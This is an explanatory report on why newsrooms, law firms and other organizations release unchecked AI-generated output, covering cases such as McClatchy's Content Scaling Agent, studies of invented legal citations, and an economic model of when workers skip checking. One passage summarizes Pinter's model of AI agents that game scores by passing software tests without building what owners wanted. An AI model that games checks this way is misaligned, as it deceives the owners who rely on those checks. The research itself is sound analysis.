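# Why organizations publish and file unchecked AI output, and how they can be held responsible

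## Why AI output needs checking and what checking costs

Unchecked AI output is text or other work that an AI system generated and that someone published, filed or delivered without anyone checking it against its sources. Since 2023, newspapers, law firms, book publishers, websites and consultancies have all released such work. Several retracted it, courts fined some of the lawyers, and one consultancy partly refunded a client. There are two main explanations, and both can apply to the same case. One is that individuals broke duties far older than AI, since reporters have always had to quote people accurately and lawyers to read the cases they cite. The other is that their organizations set deadlines, staffing and output goals that rewarded breaking those duties.

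Here, checking means comparing a claim, quotation or citation with its supposed source. Human review means that a named person must read AI output before release, and it may not include any checking. An editor can read an article closely, fix its grammar and approve it without opening a source, which leaves any made-up quotation in place. Delegation means handing the writing to an AI system, and the person or organization that delegates stays responsible for the result. Usually someone, called the signer here, also vouches for the work by name, with a byline or a lawyer's signature.

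### Three routes to release

Sometimes management orders unchecked output. In June 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT News found that Ventures Media, which publishes Elle, Marie Claire and Forbes in Belgium, was running articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. Just under half of the articles on Marie Claire's French-language Belgian site that year carried the name of one invented writer. An executive told VRT that the articles were "entirely created by AI and have not been editorially reviewed", and called them a test. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such failures kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the case.

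Staff also use AI against their employer's policy. The Danish newspaper Berlingske allows AI for research and summaries but bans it for writing articles. In May 2026 it suspended a journalist whose article contained invented quotations and experts. According to Tobitt, the journalist had tried to use a tool to summarize expert quotes from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article and made up the results.

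Unchecked AI output can also come from a supplier. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that did not exist. The list came from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, and a freelancer had produced it with an AI agent. This broke King Features' strict rule against AI-written content.

Who gains from unchecked AI output depends on how it comes to be published. At Ventures Media, managers made the decision and stood to save the cost of writers. At Berlingske, a reporter saved some time, and the newspaper had to apologize.

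### Why language models invent things

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment of text. It does not look up sources unless the developer adds a search tool. An invented source, quotation, case or fact is usually called a hallucination, or more plainly a fabrication.

Developers have known for years that AI models fabricate, and the problem persists partly because of how they grade the models. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarizes an explanation by Kalai and colleagues. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so training and evaluation on these scores favor guessing.

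Demir, an information scientist at the University at Albany, tested six text-generating models on 5,314 multiple-choice items, each asking which of five statements describes what a cited court case decided. In 1,670 of the items, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. The models picked a wrong statement in 38 to 86 percent of those items. Most were cheap, fast models running with little reasoning, so the figures are weaker evidence about the strongest systems.

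A guess of this kind looks like knowledge. People who have not read a case tend to write vaguely about it, but a model supplies a name, court, volume, page number and year whether or not the case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case of its kind, lawyers cited a 2018 appeals decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, that an AI system had invented. The judge attached the fake decision to the June 2023 sanctions opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then loaded the fake decision's full text with working hyperlinks and took days to remove it, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

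### Four kinds of error

*Varghese* is an invented source, the easiest error to describe and the easiest to look up.

AI tools can also present a paraphrase as a quotation. In April 2026 the New York Times quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre as calling members of parliament who switch parties "turncoats", a word he had not used. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The Times corrected the error more than two weeks later.

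AI output can also cite a real source that does not support the claim. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested legal research tools on state law, including whether employers may make voluntary contributions. For Alabama and Florida, Westlaw's AI tool said they may and cited real regulations, but those regulations only set out how to protest and appeal a rate.

Last, a true statement can mislead when someone applies it where it doesn't hold. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes several chatbots giving one UK nation's rules as if they applied across the UK.

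### How often it happens

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study, is the best recent measurement of how often AI invents citations in legal drafting. The researchers had eight successive ChatGPT models, each the free default in its day, write the same 92 legal documents, and looked up more than 8,000 resulting citations. GPT-3.5 models invented around 25 percent of them. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23 percent, but the newer GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57 percent.

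These rates understate how often models get citations wrong. The Princeton team counted a citation as invented only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference, so it did not count real cases that the model misdescribed. The omission matters because, according to Demir, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on one public tracker.

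*Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. This older figure still circulates, but LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study appears to cover older versions of the products.

AI output needs checking even if it is more accurate than the work of unaided lawyers, because the person who signs a document promises that the cited sources say what it claims. LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) describes a test by the benchmarking company Vals AI in which ChatGPT and three legal AI products averaged 80 percent accuracy on 210 research questions, compared with 71 percent for lawyers working without AI. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

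In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots averaged 88.1 percent on multiple choice, and the best reached 95.6 percent. Without answer options, accuracy on a one-day sample fell from about 87 to about 70 percent. When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored 88 to 96 percent scored between 19 and 70 percent.

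Over 70 percent of the chatbots' errors came from the search step, and nearly half of those came from finding a related source with different details. For instance, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian, chatbots relied on English pages that gave 10 to 12 percent, while the BBC Hindi story gave 7 percent. A person who checked the answer against the page it came from would find that the two matched. This kind of check catches answers that misreport their source, but a checker needs some knowledge of the story to notice that the source is the wrong one.

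An earlier study by European public broadcasters used a broader standard and found worse results. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported major accuracy problems in 20 percent of AI assistants' answers about the news.

### Cheap to write, slow to check

The AI products in the Vals test answered in seconds or minutes, while the lawyers took about 23 minutes per question. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a general theory on that kind of gap. In this theory, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. Past some point, under the theory, it becomes "privately rational" for a firm to release unverified work, because the firm keeps the savings and other people bear much of the harm.

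Their argument is theoretical, but legal drafting fits it. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document and cite more obscure cases. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark with over 500 later citations, while the typical case cited by one GPT-4o model had 105. A lawyer may recognize a landmark from memory but has to look up and read an obscure case.

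How long it takes to check AI output depends on the error. A database search can show whether a case exists, and a reader can check a quotation by searching the source for it. Checking whether a case supports an argument requires reading and understanding the case. Recognizing that a rule is correct but does not apply requires knowledge of the field that no single document provides.

Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors they had planted in excerpts from legal briefs. It caught 84.4 percent of them, but only about half of the wrong page references, and it averaged 15 steps per excerpt. It scored 55 percent on a measure that also penalizes false alarms, which implies that more than half of its flags were on correct citations. A person still has to separate those from the real errors. Demir's method takes less work. It accepts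 a model's answer only when a second, specialized model agrees, and sends disputed items to a person. This halved the number of wrong citations. Catalini and colleagues are wary of using AI to check AI, since systems with the same blind spots will approve the same mistakes.

When a lawyer signs a filing without checking its citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges end up searching for the missing cases. Several of the lawyers responsible have told courts that they lacked the time to check.

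### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

A lower error rate is better for readers, but it also weakens the habit of checking. Suzgun and colleagues observe that a system that fails 5 percent of the time encourages people to rely on it in a way that one that fails 30 percent of the time does not. We can see why from the rates in the Princeton study, if we assume that invented citations occur at random.

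| Model | Invented citations | Citations to check, on average, per invention found | Chance that a spot check of five finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 4 | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 15 | 29% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 81 | 6% |

A lawyer who looked up a handful of citations from GPT-3.5 would probably find a fake and learn to distrust the rest. With the best GPT-4o model, the lawyer would usually find nothing wrong and might reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time. But about 22 percent of briefs with 20 citations would still contain at least one invented case. In real filings, the fakes may be concentrated in some briefs, which would change these numbers but not the direction of the difference between the models.

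### How much AI text newspapers print

The best estimate is that about 9 percent of American newspaper articles are at least partly AI-generated. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 online articles published by 1,528 papers in the summer of 2025 through the AI-text detector Pangram. It labeled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and about 4 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 1.7 percent among papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent among smaller ones. The project has since re-scored its data with a newer detector, and its estimate for that summer is still about 9 percent (AI News Audit, *Updates*, 2026).

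Two of the researchers work for Pangram's maker. A separate evaluation found that the detector's false alarm rate was 0.08 percent, far too low to produce the result, but a rival detector labeled only 78 percent of the same articles as AI. The result is also more than a year old. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that the share of all web pages containing AI text rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25 percent by August 2026.

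Newspaper readers seldom learn of AI use. Russell and colleagues read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 96.5 percent of the authors and 94 percent of the publishers had not disclosed any AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy.

A detector can show that AI wrote a text, but not whether anyone checked it. The closest evidence on checking comes from a smaller comparison in the same study, which found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 5 of 100 labeled human. Small local papers publish more AI text, so part of the gap may come from understaffed newsrooms. Even so, nobody caught the errors in those 41 articles before publication.

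### Only the caught cases are visible

Nobody knows how much unchecked AI output organizations release. The known cases are those in which someone noticed an error and made it public, or, as UNC Law Library writes of court filings, "the instances when someone got caught". The detection probability is the chance that someone finds an error in released work and traces it to whoever released it. No one has measured it for newspapers, law firms or consultancies.

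Some discoveries on Tobitt's list were nearly accidental. The Mississippi Free Press grew suspicious of a columnist because the name on an invoice did not match the byline, and then found that the columnist did not exist. The Telegraph printed a chatbot's offer of "two additional subheads" in the middle of a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Other cases took more work. A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC went through 53 blog posts by the paper's former editor-in-chief, Peter Vandermeersch, and found unverifiable quotations in 15 of them.

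The record therefore probably leans toward errors that are easy to prove. A reader can spot a leftover prompt or a citation to a nonexistent book without expertise, but a real court decision that does not quite support the argument can go unnoticed in a filing until someone on the other side has a reason to read it.

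## A model of when workers stop checking

Skipping a check saves the worker time at once, while the harm from a missed error may come later, fall on someone else or never occur. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. In the model, a rational worker who knows exactly how often the AI system errs still releases its output unchecked under some conditions, and the employer ends up worse off than before AI arrived. The model formalizes the explanation that organizations give workers an incentive to skip checks.

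### The worker's choices

For each task, the worker chooses d, the probability of handing the task to AI, and s, the effort they put into checking what the AI produced. Both range from 0 to 1, and d = 0 means doing everything by hand.

A worker who puts effort s into checking catches a share φ(s) of the AI's errors. This share is zero without effort and rises with effort, but at a slowing rate. In the paper's main example, φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's checking skill. At full effort (s = 1), a worker with skill 0.1 catches 17 percent of the errors and a worker with skill 1 catches 67 percent.

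A worker who finds an error throws the output away and redoes the task by hand. If p_w is the chance that the worker gets a task right unaided and p_a is the AI's chance, the overall chance of good work is

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The terms stand, in order, for successful hand work, AI output that was right from the start, and AI errors that the worker caught and then fixed. The labor involved is

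cost(d, s) = (1 − d)C_w + d·K(s), with K(s) = C_v(s) + φ(s)(1 − p_a)C_w + C_a

Here C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand and K(s) is the cost of delegating it. K(s) combines the cost of checking (C_v(s)), the expected cost of redoing wrong answers, and the cost of running the AI (C_a), which is close to zero. A worker who finds an error bears the cost of both checking and redoing the task.

### Two sets of stakes

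The worker gains b_W when the work is right and loses l_W when it is wrong. The firm has its own gain and loss, b_I and l_I:

U_W = b_W·p − l_W(1 − p) − cost

U_I = b_I·p − l_I(1 − p) − ξ·cost

The factor ξ is the share of the worker's labor that the firm counts as its own cost. It is usually below 1, since an extra hour from a salaried employee may cost the firm little.

The worker chooses d and s to maximize U_W, and the firm gets whatever U_I results.

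### A worked example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a worker who gets 75 percent of tasks right and an AI that gets 65 percent right. The worker gains 8 from good work and loses 6 from bad work, while the firm gains 14 and loses 12. They set ξ to 0.3. Running the AI is free, and checking costs s. Doing a task by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency. The units are arbitrary, and the researchers chose the values to make the effects visible.

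For a worker with efficiency 0.5, the labor of doing a task by hand subtracts 2.5 from the payoff. Working by hand gives the worker 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 and the firm 6.75. Delegating without checking gives the worker 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, because it removes that labor, while the firm gets 4.9.

Whether the worker checks depends on skill, α. Catching and redoing a wrong answer is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker. The AI errs 35 percent of the time, so catching every error would be worth an average of 2.8 per task. The first bit of effort therefore returns 2α × 2.8, or 5.6α, per unit of cost. Below a skill of 1/5.6, about 0.18, the return is less than the cost and the worker does not check at all.

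| Worker's choice | Chance the work is right | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand work | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Unchecked delegation | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checked delegation, skill 0.3 | 71% | 3.2 | 6.25 |
| Checked delegation, skill 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

When the worker's skill is 1, everyone gains. The worker spends effort of about 0.68, catches 58 percent of the AI's errors, and puts in less than half the labor needed to do the task by hand.

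A worker with skill 0.3 checks AI output and could truthfully tell a manager so, but the firm is still worse off than it was before AI. The firm breaks even only when the worker's skill reaches about 0.37.

### The rule behind skipping the check

Unchecked delegation beats hand work for the worker when

(p_w − p_a)(b_W + l_W) < C_w − C_a

The left side is what the worker expects to lose by relying on the less accurate AI, and the right side is the labor saved. In the example, 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 is less than 2.5, so the worker relies on the AI. For the firm, the same comparison is 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 against 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, so it loses 1.85 on average whenever the worker does this.

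*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) independently derives the same rule for a person deciding whether to accept an AI's advice. The person accepts if the AI's shortfall in accuracy is smaller than the effort of working alone divided by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. Higher stakes reduce the shortfall a person will accept, but it reaches zero only if working alone takes no effort. So people can rely too much on AI without being careless or overestimating it.

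How far worker and firm disagree depends a lot on ξ, and also on the firm's total stake. If the firm bore the full cost of the worker's labor, it would compare 2.6 with 2.5 and would barely care which method the worker used. With ξ at 0.3, the firm would itself prefer unchecked output to hand work if its total stake fell from 26 to below 7.5.

Huang and colleagues assume that, after this discount on labor, good work matters more to the firm than to the worker. The assumption seems right for Berlingske, which had banned AI-written articles, but it is harder to apply to Ventures Media, whose own managers chose to publish without editing.

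### Why behavior switches suddenly

For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is linear in d, so each extra task delegated adds or subtracts the same amount. The best choice is therefore to delegate everything or nothing. When a small change in ability turns that amount from positive to negative, or the reverse, the worker switches between delegating everything and delegating nothing.

Suppose two workers are both poor checkers, with a checking skill of 0.1. The first has an efficiency just above 0.72 and does everything by hand. The second is just below 0.72 and delegates everything without checking. The firm gets about 7.1 from the first and 4.9 from the second, although they are almost equally good at the job.

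Checking skill can cause such a jump too. At efficiency 0.8, working by hand is so easy that unchecked delegation isn't worthwhile. A worker with checking skill 0.35 ignores the AI, while one with skill 0.36 delegates every task and checks with an effort of about 0.76. The firm gets slightly less from the more skilled worker, about 7.05 against 7.2, because the skill is high enough to make delegation worthwhile for the worker but not yet for the firm.

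The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual. For the worker with efficiency 0.5, effort rises from zero at skill 0.18 to about 0.5 at skill 0.3. The change becomes a jump if a little checking finds almost no errors, as Huang and colleagues show with a different detection function. Reading a court opinion may well be like this, since the first page is rarely enough to tell whether the case supports the argument. A worker would then either read the opinion properly or not read it.

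### Penalties that may never come

Huang and colleagues treat the worker's loss l_W as a single number. It can be split into the detection probability q and the penalty P that follows detection:

l_W = q × P

The split is an addition to their model. With it, workers skip the check when (p_w − p_a)(b_W + qP) < C_w − C_a, so a severe penalty has little effect if errors are rarely discovered.

In the worked example, the expected penalty is 6, but a worker with checking skill 0.1 starts to check only when the expected penalty exceeds about 14.4. If half of all errors are traced, the penalty for a traced error must exceed about 29 to reach that threshold. If one in twenty is traced, it must exceed about 288, which is 36 times the reward for good work.

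Even this is probably too optimistic, since a worker whose error stays hidden usually keeps the reward. A freelancer, for example, gets paid for a flawed reading list if nobody questions it. Good work is then worth only q(b_W + P) more to the worker than bad work, so when errors are less likely to be caught, both the reward and the penalty give the worker less reason to check.

An old idea in economics is to make up for rare inspection with large stakes. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study a client who buys text from an AI provider and can pay for a closer inspection. In their model, the client can push inspection costs towards zero by inspecting less and less often and promising larger and larger payments when an inspection turns out well. There is no best contract, because a more extreme one always does better. They regard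 this as unrealistic. A best contract does exist if the client cannot commit to an inspection rate, or if payment after an inspection cannot exceed payment without one.

Penalties are also limited, because people can only lose what they have. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) considers a provider who pledges to pay if the work fails. The pledge must be at least the value at stake divided by the chance of proving the failure. A client with $100,000 at stake and a one-in-four chance of proving a failure would need a pledge of $400,000, which the provider must be able to pay and a court must be willing to enforce. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, lists the United States among the places where courts award only the actual loss, which is too little to make up for failures that nobody proves.

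### What the firm can change

Huang and colleagues try several remedies, and most of them help with some workers and hurt with others.

**Paying for checking.** Suppose the firm can observe checking effort and pays 0.2 per unit of it. For the worker with efficiency 0.5, the minimum skill at which checking is worthwhile falls from 0.18 to 0.14. A worker with skill 0.3 raises effort from about 0.5 to 0.75, and the firm's payoff rises from 6.25 to 6.56 after paying the reward. But effort is hard to observe, and a firm that pays for signed review forms may get signatures without any checking.

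If checking and speed cost the same to improve, training a worker to check better is usually the cheapest way to bring them up to the firm's standard. Equal cost is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual costs.

**Sharing the gains.** The firm can give workers part of its benefit from good work. A transfer of 1 would move a poor checker with efficiency 0.71 from unchecked delegation back to hand work, raising the firm's payoff from 4.9 to about 6.3. The same transfer would not change the behavior of a poor checker with efficiency 0.5, and the firm's payoff would fall from 4.9 to 4.25. Huang and colleagues get better results when the firm sets a different transfer for each worker, but part of the improvement comes from their assumption that motivated staff bring an extra benefit that grows with the transfer.

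Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who solve a task correctly without accepting the AI's answer. A bonus equal to the effort divided by the person's chance of success removes the bias towards the AI, which in the worked example is 2.5/0.75, or about 3.3. If the firm paid this on top of normal wages, its payoff would be 4.25, worse than if it tolerated unchecked output. A bonus of about 1.5 is enough to change the worker's choice and leaves the firm with about 5.65. Holstein and colleagues avoid the extra expense by taking the bonus out of the ordinary reward.

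**Buying better AI** can lower quality. In the model, a poor checker with efficiency 0.75 does everything by hand when the AI is right 65 percent of the time. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the worker starts delegating everything unchecked. The share of work that is right falls from 75 to 70 percent, and the firm's payoff drops from about 7.1 to 6.2. The payoff recovers only when the AI is right about 73.6 percent of the time, almost as often as the worker.

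Better AI also makes checking less worthwhile for workers who already delegate, because there are fewer errors to find. At efficiency 0.5, the skill a worker needs before checking is worthwhile rises from 0.18 to 0.21. The Princeton figures on invented citations suggested that rarer errors weaken the habit of checking. In the model, rarer errors reduce checking even though workers decide by calculation rather than habit.

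### One clinician and 38 cases

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to data from radiology, where researchers can compare a person's answers with those of experts. The dataset, Collab-CXR, covers 33 clinicians and 324 patient cases. Each clinician read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Huang and colleagues analyzed one clinician and 38 cases.

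A reading counted as right only if it matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right 44.7 percent of the time, the AI alone 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI 39.5 percent, so the AI made this clinician slightly worse. The researchers inferred a checking skill of 0.108 from these figures and concluded that the clinician would do best working without the AI.

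This shows that the model's quantities can be calculated from workplace records. It does not show that people behave as the model predicts, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that it does. The study told clinicians when to use the AI, so this clinician never chose whether to delegate. The researchers worked out the stakes by assuming that the clinician did the amount of checking that was best for the clinician.

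They also made two important adjustments to the data. They subtracted an estimate of the time the clinician spent on the software, which brought the average with AI down to 116.8, against 172.5 for unaided work. Without that subtraction, the clinician took longer with the AI than without it. They also left out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI answer, because the model doesn't account for that mistake.

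### Why the firm may buy the wrong amount of checking

So far the firm wants more checking than the worker provides. But the amount the firm wants can also be wrong from everyone else's point of view.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check too little because others bear much of the harm, and they expect competition to make this worse. They think people adopted chatbots and coding assistants early because users could judge the output in seconds. Output from longer and more consequential tasks can't be judged that quickly. They propose liability that makes firms bear the harm, and they think some firms will make a business of guaranteeing results.

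In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to raising a score, for example by passing a software test without building what the owner wanted. Owners can pay for verification that makes this diversion less attractive to the agents. Pinter finds that firms could verify too much or too little.

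Diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms at once. Each owner treats that risk as given and ignores how much its own verification protects the others, so owners verify too little. Competition for workers pushes them to verify too much. When all firms verify more, they produce more and compete for the same workers, which drives up pay, so each owner earns less from verification than expected. A small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off if there were no shared risk, but with that risk, whether a cut helps depends on which effect is larger. In Pinter's one-sector model, moving some money from AI capacity to verification helps, starting from the mix that owners would choose for themselves.

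The owners in Pinter's model check a machine's behavior, so the model applies to newspapers and law firms only by analogy. The shared loss plausibly has a counterpart there, since a few fake citations can make judges suspicious of every brief. The wage effect seems less relevant to a single trade because it depends on a whole economy drawing on a fixed number of workers.

How the client pays also matters. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a client who hires an agent and pays it a share of the output's value. The agent secretly chooses an AI model and how much computing to spend. Below a certain share, the agent uses the cheap model, and above it the agent may switch abruptly to the better one. Adding a flat fee doesn't change the agent's effort, because the agent collects the fee regardless of effort.

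Even a fully informed client settles for less than the best possible work, because better work requires giving the agent a larger share of the value. Suppose the agent needs a share of at least 16 percent to do any work with a given AI model. The client does best by offering 40 percent, the square root of 0.16, and the agent then delivers 60 percent of the quality the model could reach. A level of 84 percent would maximize the combined gains to client and agent.

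Sreenivas and Larson also add a fixed cost of verifying the result. This cost affects whether hiring the agent is worthwhile, but not the client's offer or the agent's behavior. They assume that the client verifies every time and leave occasional verification for later research, so their model cannot be used to determine how often a client should check.

### Habit, trust, deadlines and ignorance

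The worker in the basic model decides once, with full information and unlimited time. Real workers differ in all three ways, and Huang and colleagues cover some of these differences in extensions to the model.

When the model includes a deadline, some people who would have worked by hand no longer have time to. Those who are also poor checkers delegate to AI without checking its output, and the firm loses value. These workers would have avoided AI without the deadline, so a manager who sets one has in effect chosen unchecked delegation for them.

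Overestimating the AI's accuracy has a similar effect. Suppose the poor checker with efficiency 0.75 believes the AI is right 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 65. The worker then delegates everything, and the firm gets 4.9 instead of about 7.1. Too little trust also hurts the firm, because good checkers then don't use AI on work it would have improved.

Explaining habit requires a model that follows people over time. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents one in which skill grows with practice and fades with delegation, and people delegate more whenever the AI performs better than they do. If the share of delegated work stays fixed, skill settles at one level. If people adjust it, they drift towards either full skill with no delegation or full delegation with no skill. With an AI of skill 0.5 and the paper's default settings, the balance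 point between these outcomes is a skill of 0.5 with a third of tasks delegated. Someone who starts with less skill and more delegation than that becomes dependent on the AI, and a more capable AI makes more people dependent. Dependent people's performance can improve at first and later fall below what they would have managed without AI.

In that model, skill means the ability to do the task. Checking AI output probably depends on the same ability, which is the worry behind what Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so if AI does that work, fewer of them become seniors who can tell when the AI is wrong. Neither paper measures this in a workplace.

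Incentives work least well on workers who don't know that AI systems invent sources. In the model, such a worker believes that p_a is close to 1, so the expected gain from checking is close to zero at any level of skill. Raising the penalty barely helps, because the worker doesn't expect to make the mistake that the firm or court would punish.

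## McClatchy: repackaging news with AI to raise output

The newspaper chain McClatchy decided to use AI and left much of the checking to reporters, whereas in the model of delegation the worker decides whether to use it. McClatchy owns 29 American daily newspapers in 14 states, including the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and the Kansas City Star. The hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought it in 2020, after it went bankrupt. Early in 2026 some of its papers began using the Content Scaling Agent, an in-house tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude and rewrites reporters' published articles.

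### How one story becomes several

TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes the tool from screenshots and from accounts of a staff meeting on March 17, 2026. A journalist enters the address of one or more McClatchy articles, then chooses a length between 200 and 1,500 words and up to five target audiences. The tool can also produce a bulleted summary called "What to Know", a script for a short video, or a "discover explainer" of 400 to 800 words with phrases chosen to do well on Google.

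In April, for example, the Miami Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words about the supermarket chain Publix and the scales on which customers have weighed themselves for decades. Eight days later it published a 212-word bulleted version, with a link to the original and a note about AI.

Repackaged articles ought to be easy to check, because the source is often a single article whose writer usually works for the same paper. A lawyer checking a brief may have to look up dozens of unfamiliar cases. But Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, said the company was experimenting with making articles from reporters' notes, according to New York Times passages in Slashdot's *Newspaper Chain's Reporters Withhold Their Bylines to Protest 'AI-Assisted' Articles* (2026). Those articles would be harder to check, because no editor has gone over the notes and often only the reporter knows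 what they mean.

The tool's instructions require a person to review each article before publication. McClatchy's public policy assigned this review to editors, but in practice the company also involved the reporters who wrote the originals. According to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the Bee's newsroom learned of the tool only because an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own piece.

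### Whose name goes on the article

The credit on an AI version varied by newspaper, as TheWrap found.

| Newspaper | Credit on the AI version |
|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times, Pennsylvania | "Reporting by" the original reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee | "Edited by" a top editor, "produced with AI assistance" |
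| Wichita Eagle and Raleigh News & Observer | The reporter's ordinary byline, after substantial reworking |

Most of the variation came from union contracts. Contracts at the Herald and the Bee gave reporters some control over their bylines, while the Centre Daily Times had no union at the time. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said at the March meeting that the company would use reporters' names unless their contracts let them refuse, in which case it would publish the AI version without crediting them.

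Nelson wanted reporters' bylines to help the articles rank higher in search results, not to show that the reporters vouched for them. He said the names gave the articles "authority" with Google. So the company wanted the benefit of reporters' names whether or not the reporters had agreed to sign.

McClatchy also made its use of AI less visible. After an April 7 update, the tool stopped automatically adding an AI notice to its Google explainers, so reporters had to add it themselves. The same month, McClatchy took its public AI guidelines off the Herald's website.

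### Why the company wanted more articles

Nelson told the March meeting, "We need more stories and we need more inventory." In online publishing, inventory usually means page space that a site can sell to advertisers. Executives also said that more articles would eventually bring in new subscribers.

They explained the financial pressure at a staff town hall in late spring, and the reporter Mark Keierleber obtained a recording. Revenue was $34 million lower than a year earlier, according to WNIP's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, a trade newsletter article based partly on an interview with Keierleber. McClatchy's sites were gaining fewer than 4 million new "known users" a month, down from 15 million. The company had missed its pageview targets and begun to lose digital subscribers.

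The chief executive, Tony Hunter, told the same meeting that changes at Google had cut traffic by 40 percent, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*. By his own estimate, about half of the loss came from people using AI answer services instead of search, and the other half from the AI summaries that Google places above its links. He had a reason to blame Google, since McClatchy had filed an antitrust suit against Google's parent company in January.

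Each version costs very little to generate, so it can make sense to publish many and hope a few do well. Keierleber told WNIP that executives seemed to be thinking this way. But somebody still has to check every version, including the ones hardly anyone reads.

The company also pressured individual journalists to use AI. It wrote AI use into job descriptions and performance reviews. Nearly all of its advertisements for reporting jobs sought people who could "leverage AI tools", according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Nelson said that "defiant" journalists would fall behind, and executives at the town hall warned reluctant staff that their jobs were at risk.

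### The Swalwell article

In April 2026 the Bee used the tool for an article on Eric Swalwell, a member of Congress who later resigned, and the women who accused him of sexual assault. One sentence merged the accounts of different accusers. The reporters behind the original story reviewed the AI version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake. The paper later removed the line without publishing a correction, which apparently breached McClatchy's policy, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

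Greg Farmer, the executive vice president of local news, gave a milder account. He said the paper's journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it was factual, and that an editor had then changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. By either account, the Bee changed a sentence about sexual assault allegations without telling readers of the earlier version.

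A mistake like this is hard to spot because each detail can be true of somebody. A reviewer who searches the original for each detail will find it, but will see the problem only by keeping track of which woman said what. Because the women are anonymous, the reviewer has no names to compare, and people outside the newsroom are unlikely to notice the mistake.

A labor negotiator for McClatchy had told the Bee's union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". Reviewers who believed the company's claim would have had little reason to look closely, just as workers in the model check less when they overestimate the AI's accuracy.

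### The museum article and the brewery

A Centre Daily Times reporter wrote that the Pennsylvania Military Museum was under renovation and would not reopen until the following year. The AI system later reworked the story for people searching for things to do over the weekend of Memorial Day, the American holiday honoring the war dead. The new version said that the museum was still closed. According to WNIP, it added little new information and was full of AI-generated bullet points.

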